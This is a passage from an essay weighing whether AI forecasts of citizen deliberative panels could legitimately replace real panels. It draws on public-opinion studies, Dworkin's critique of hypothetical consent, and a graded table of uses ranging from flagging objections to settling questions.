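Forecasting doesn't correct any of this. An AI trained on human panels learns how much weight panel members give to pigs' interests, and it scores best by reproducing that weight. Somebody could instead ask it what a panel including people from 2080 would decide, but no audit could check the answer.

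### Would the public accept binding panels?

Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, surveyed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Respondents watched a video about panels, then made five choices, each between two imaginary panels. The researchers varied the panels' features at random to measure the effect of each. On average, respondents rated panels 4.85 out of 7 as a way to involve citizens in political decisions.

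Respondents were less keen on giving panels power. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials, and 5.7 points more likely to choose a panel that included politicians and other officials alongside citizens. They also preferred large panels, random selection and clear majorities. The effect of binding power was small, and respondents had to choose one of two panels each time, so the result doesn't show that most people would reject a binding panel outright.

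People who trusted their fellow citizens to make political decisions were more open to binding panels, and so were the roughly 4% who had taken part in a panel. So some people are willing to trust panels in a way that Lafont thinks they have no reason to. Lafont's argument is about whether that trust is justified, so this finding doesn't refute it.

A harder test is whether people accept decisions they dislike. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether Ireland should introduce a basic income, then described an imaginary process that ended with the opposite of what they wanted. In some versions a citizens' assembly had recommended that outcome, in others it had recommended against it and lost, and in the rest there was no assembly. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. The table shows the effects on two scales from 0 to 10:

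| Feature of the process | How fair people thought it was | How willing they were to accept the result |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly met and the final decision followed its advice | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| An assembly met and the final decision went against its advice | +0.5 | No clear effect |
| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

The assembly helped, mainly among people with little trust in politicians, but giving everyone a vote helped more. This counts against the idea that forecasts could replace public decisions, because a forecast gives nobody a vote, though neither study tested a forecast. Researchers could easily add a version in which no assembly met and an AI predicted what it would have said. If people accepted the prediction as readily as a real assembly's advice, that would show the practice was politically feasible, but not that it was legitimate.

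### What is lost when nobody meets

The political philosopher John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them behind a veil of ignorance. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I knew what it was worth. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle you to make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

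Dworkin allows that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to a good argument. If two poker players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, one player might argue for throwing in the hand because both would have agreed to that beforehand. The underlying argument is that throwing it in is fair. If the other player can show that it isn't, the imaginary agreement gives no further reason to do it.

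The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes most modern social contract theories as hypothetical in two ways. They are about what people would agree to if surveyed, and they replace actual people with better-informed or more impartial versions. In a deliberative poll, a few hundred people actually become better informed and are then surveyed. If the poll is only forecast, both steps remain hypothetical, even for the people who would have been on the panel.

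Panels differ from the painting case because deliberation gives people more information, not less. Telling someone "you would agree if you knew more" is less insulting than holding them to what they would have said in ignorance. But they still have not agreed. If a salesman can predict that I would buy a better mattress after a weekend of studying mattresses, that does not entitle him to charge my card today.

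Dworkin's main exception is the unconscious patient. A doctor may give a bleeding man a transfusion if she has every reason to believe that he would consent. This exception only weakly supports a company that relies on panel forecasts because its chatbot has to answer within seconds and can't convene a panel first. The doctor relies on what this particular patient wants now, while a panel forecast describes what other people would want after changing their minds. The company can also usually ask the user.

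These arguments affect the possible grounds for a panel's authority quite differently:

| Ground | With a real panel | With only an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is evidence of what is right | Yes, if panels tend to be right | Yes, though forecasting errors weaken it |
| The panel gives reasons that others can examine | Yes, if it publishes them | Only if the AI supplies the arguments too |
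| People consented | Only if the public agreed to the arrangement | No, unless the public agreed to use forecasts |
| Citizens took part | Yes, but only a few | No |
| Someone can be held to account | Members can explain their votes, and officials can answer for what they do with them | Only the people who run or use the AI |

A panel's verdict is evidence about the right answer however we learn it, so a forecast of the verdict is evidence too. If panels are right 80% of the time and an AI predicts their verdicts correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the panel is right, its forecasts match the right answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. But a forecast can't supply consent or participation, because those require people to have actually consented or taken part.

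### A perfect forecast of a wrong verdict

By the same calculation, predicting panels more accurately can make an AI's moral answers slightly worse. If panels are right on only 40% of some class of questions, an AI that predicts their verdicts correctly 90% of the time is right on 42%, and one that predicts them perfectly is right on 40%.

Private sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. Suppose organisers had held 20 panels on the subject in 1950, with careful briefings by doctors, clergy and lawyers, and all 20 had voted to keep the law. An AI that gave each verdict a 99% chance would have had an almost perfect Brier score. Most people in England today would say that all 20 verdicts were wrong.

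Further testing of the forecasts, even against 200 more panels, would not have revealed the mistake, because the AI would have kept its excellent score. People would have calculated the same score whether they thought the law was cruel or just. To find the mistake, they would have had to argue about the law itself, and perhaps listen to the men it sent to prison. Briefings from a wider range of people might have changed the verdicts, but an accurate AI would have changed its forecasts to match and kept the same score.

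### Can occasional real panels restore what is lost?

A defender of forecasts can point out that random audits keep real citizens involved, since any question might go to a panel and anyone might be on it. Audits do make the forecaster's operators accountable for accuracy, because they can't invent verdicts for long without someone noticing.

Audit panels would restore rather little participation. Ten panels of 400 members each would involve 4,000 people a year. Britain has about 54 million adults, so each adult's chance of being picked would be about 1 in 13,500 a year, or about 1 in 225 over 60 years. The panels would deliberate on the audited questions, and forecasts would settle the rest. A person harmed by one of those forecasts would know only that a panel had considered a different question.

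Lawsuits suggest a better arrangement than random audits. In the United States most civil cases end without a trial, and lawyers often negotiate settlements by predicting what a court would award. So people already rely on forecasts of juries, and few object to this in principle. But both sides have to accept a settlement, and either can refuse and go to court. With random audits, chance decides which questions get a real panel, so the people affected can't reject a forecast or insist on a panel.

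Organisers could also give people a right to demand a real panel. For example, 10,000 signatures might suspend any rule that relied on a forecast until a panel had considered it. This would let people contest a decision, but Lafont's objection would apply again if the panel had the final word.

Parliament could also authorise the use of forecasts by law. Many countries raise pensions in line with a price index, which is binding only because elected politicians passed a law that they can repeal. A law could similarly require companies to follow panel forecasts on certain minor questions. This is probably the most convincing way to make forecasts binding, but their authority would come from the real consent behind the law. Parliament could make a coin toss binding in the same way, so a forecast's accuracy would only be a reason to pass the law.

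### The best case on each side

Critics' best argument against AI stand-ins is that democracy is partly about persuading people, which holds even if the AI makes no mistakes. Lafont discusses a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit to give control of criminal sentencing to a commission that includes ordinary citizens, so that politicians can't exploit anger about a terrible crime. Lafont answers that the death penalty is unlikely to return in Europe because most citizens have settled their views against it. If a commission had kept it out while the public remained unconvinced, the next angry campaign might bring it back.

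A forecast bypasses the public more than the commission does, because not even a few hundred people hear the arguments. A government could follow accurate forecasts for 20 years and end up with sensible laws that hardly anyone had been persuaded to support. People would also lose the chance to reach decisions that surprised everyone, including themselves.

The best defence of forecasts is that they improve on what would happen without them. A chatbot company makes thousands of small decisions about how its product should behave, and it will never convene panels on most of them. Its employees decide, and they may have similar backgrounds and a financial interest in the result. A forecast gives them evidence about what informed outsiders would object to. If the company has to publish the forecast, outsiders can use it too, for example to ask the company to justify going ahead when 80% of a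 panel was forecast to object.

The critics are right about decisions that citizens would otherwise make, and the defenders are right about many decisions that citizens would never have heard of. The hard cases are decisions that a company or ministry now makes privately but that the public ought to make. A forecast might improve those decisions but also make it easier to keep them private.

### Some uses need less authority than others

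How much all this matters depends on what people do with a forecast. The table uses the example of chatbot help with personal messages, starting with the least demanding use:

| Use | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging likely objections | Warning designers that many panel members would dislike a condolence letter written entirely by a chatbot | Useful information, with people still making the decision |
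| Choosing a default | Adding "written with AI help" unless the sender removes it | Good evidence, and an easy way for those affected to change the setting |
| Breaking a tie | Choosing between two labels that the responsible officials consider equally good | Prior agreement to use forecasts by the people entitled to decide |
| Settling a question | Banning undisclosed help, with no appeal | Consent, a chance to take part and someone to hold to account |

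A forecast needs hardly any moral authority when designers use it to flag objections. If it is wrong, they waste a little time on a problem that doesn't exist, or miss one they might have missed anyway. Even someone who thinks panels are often wrong can use the forecast to see which arguments to prepare for.

Defaults need more care, since many people never change them. They can also affect people who have no access to the setting. If the sender removes the label from a message, the recipient can't put it back, so the default is closer to a decision for the recipient.

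A forecast is a less neutral way to break ties than the coin toss people already accept. A coin favours each side about half the time, while a forecast favours whichever side the panel would support. If the panel would oppose the same religious minority in 50 ties, the minority would win about 25 of them by coin toss and perhaps none by forecast. Officials who want to be fair to small groups may prefer the coin.

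Settling a question is the use of a forecast that no level of accuracy can justify by itself. The same holds for the definition of harm in LawZero's guardrail. Humans who read a panel forecast before choosing the definition are using the forecast to flag objections. If the forecast fixed the definition automatically, it would settle for millions of people what the AI may do, though none of them had agreed to this or taken part in a panel on the question.
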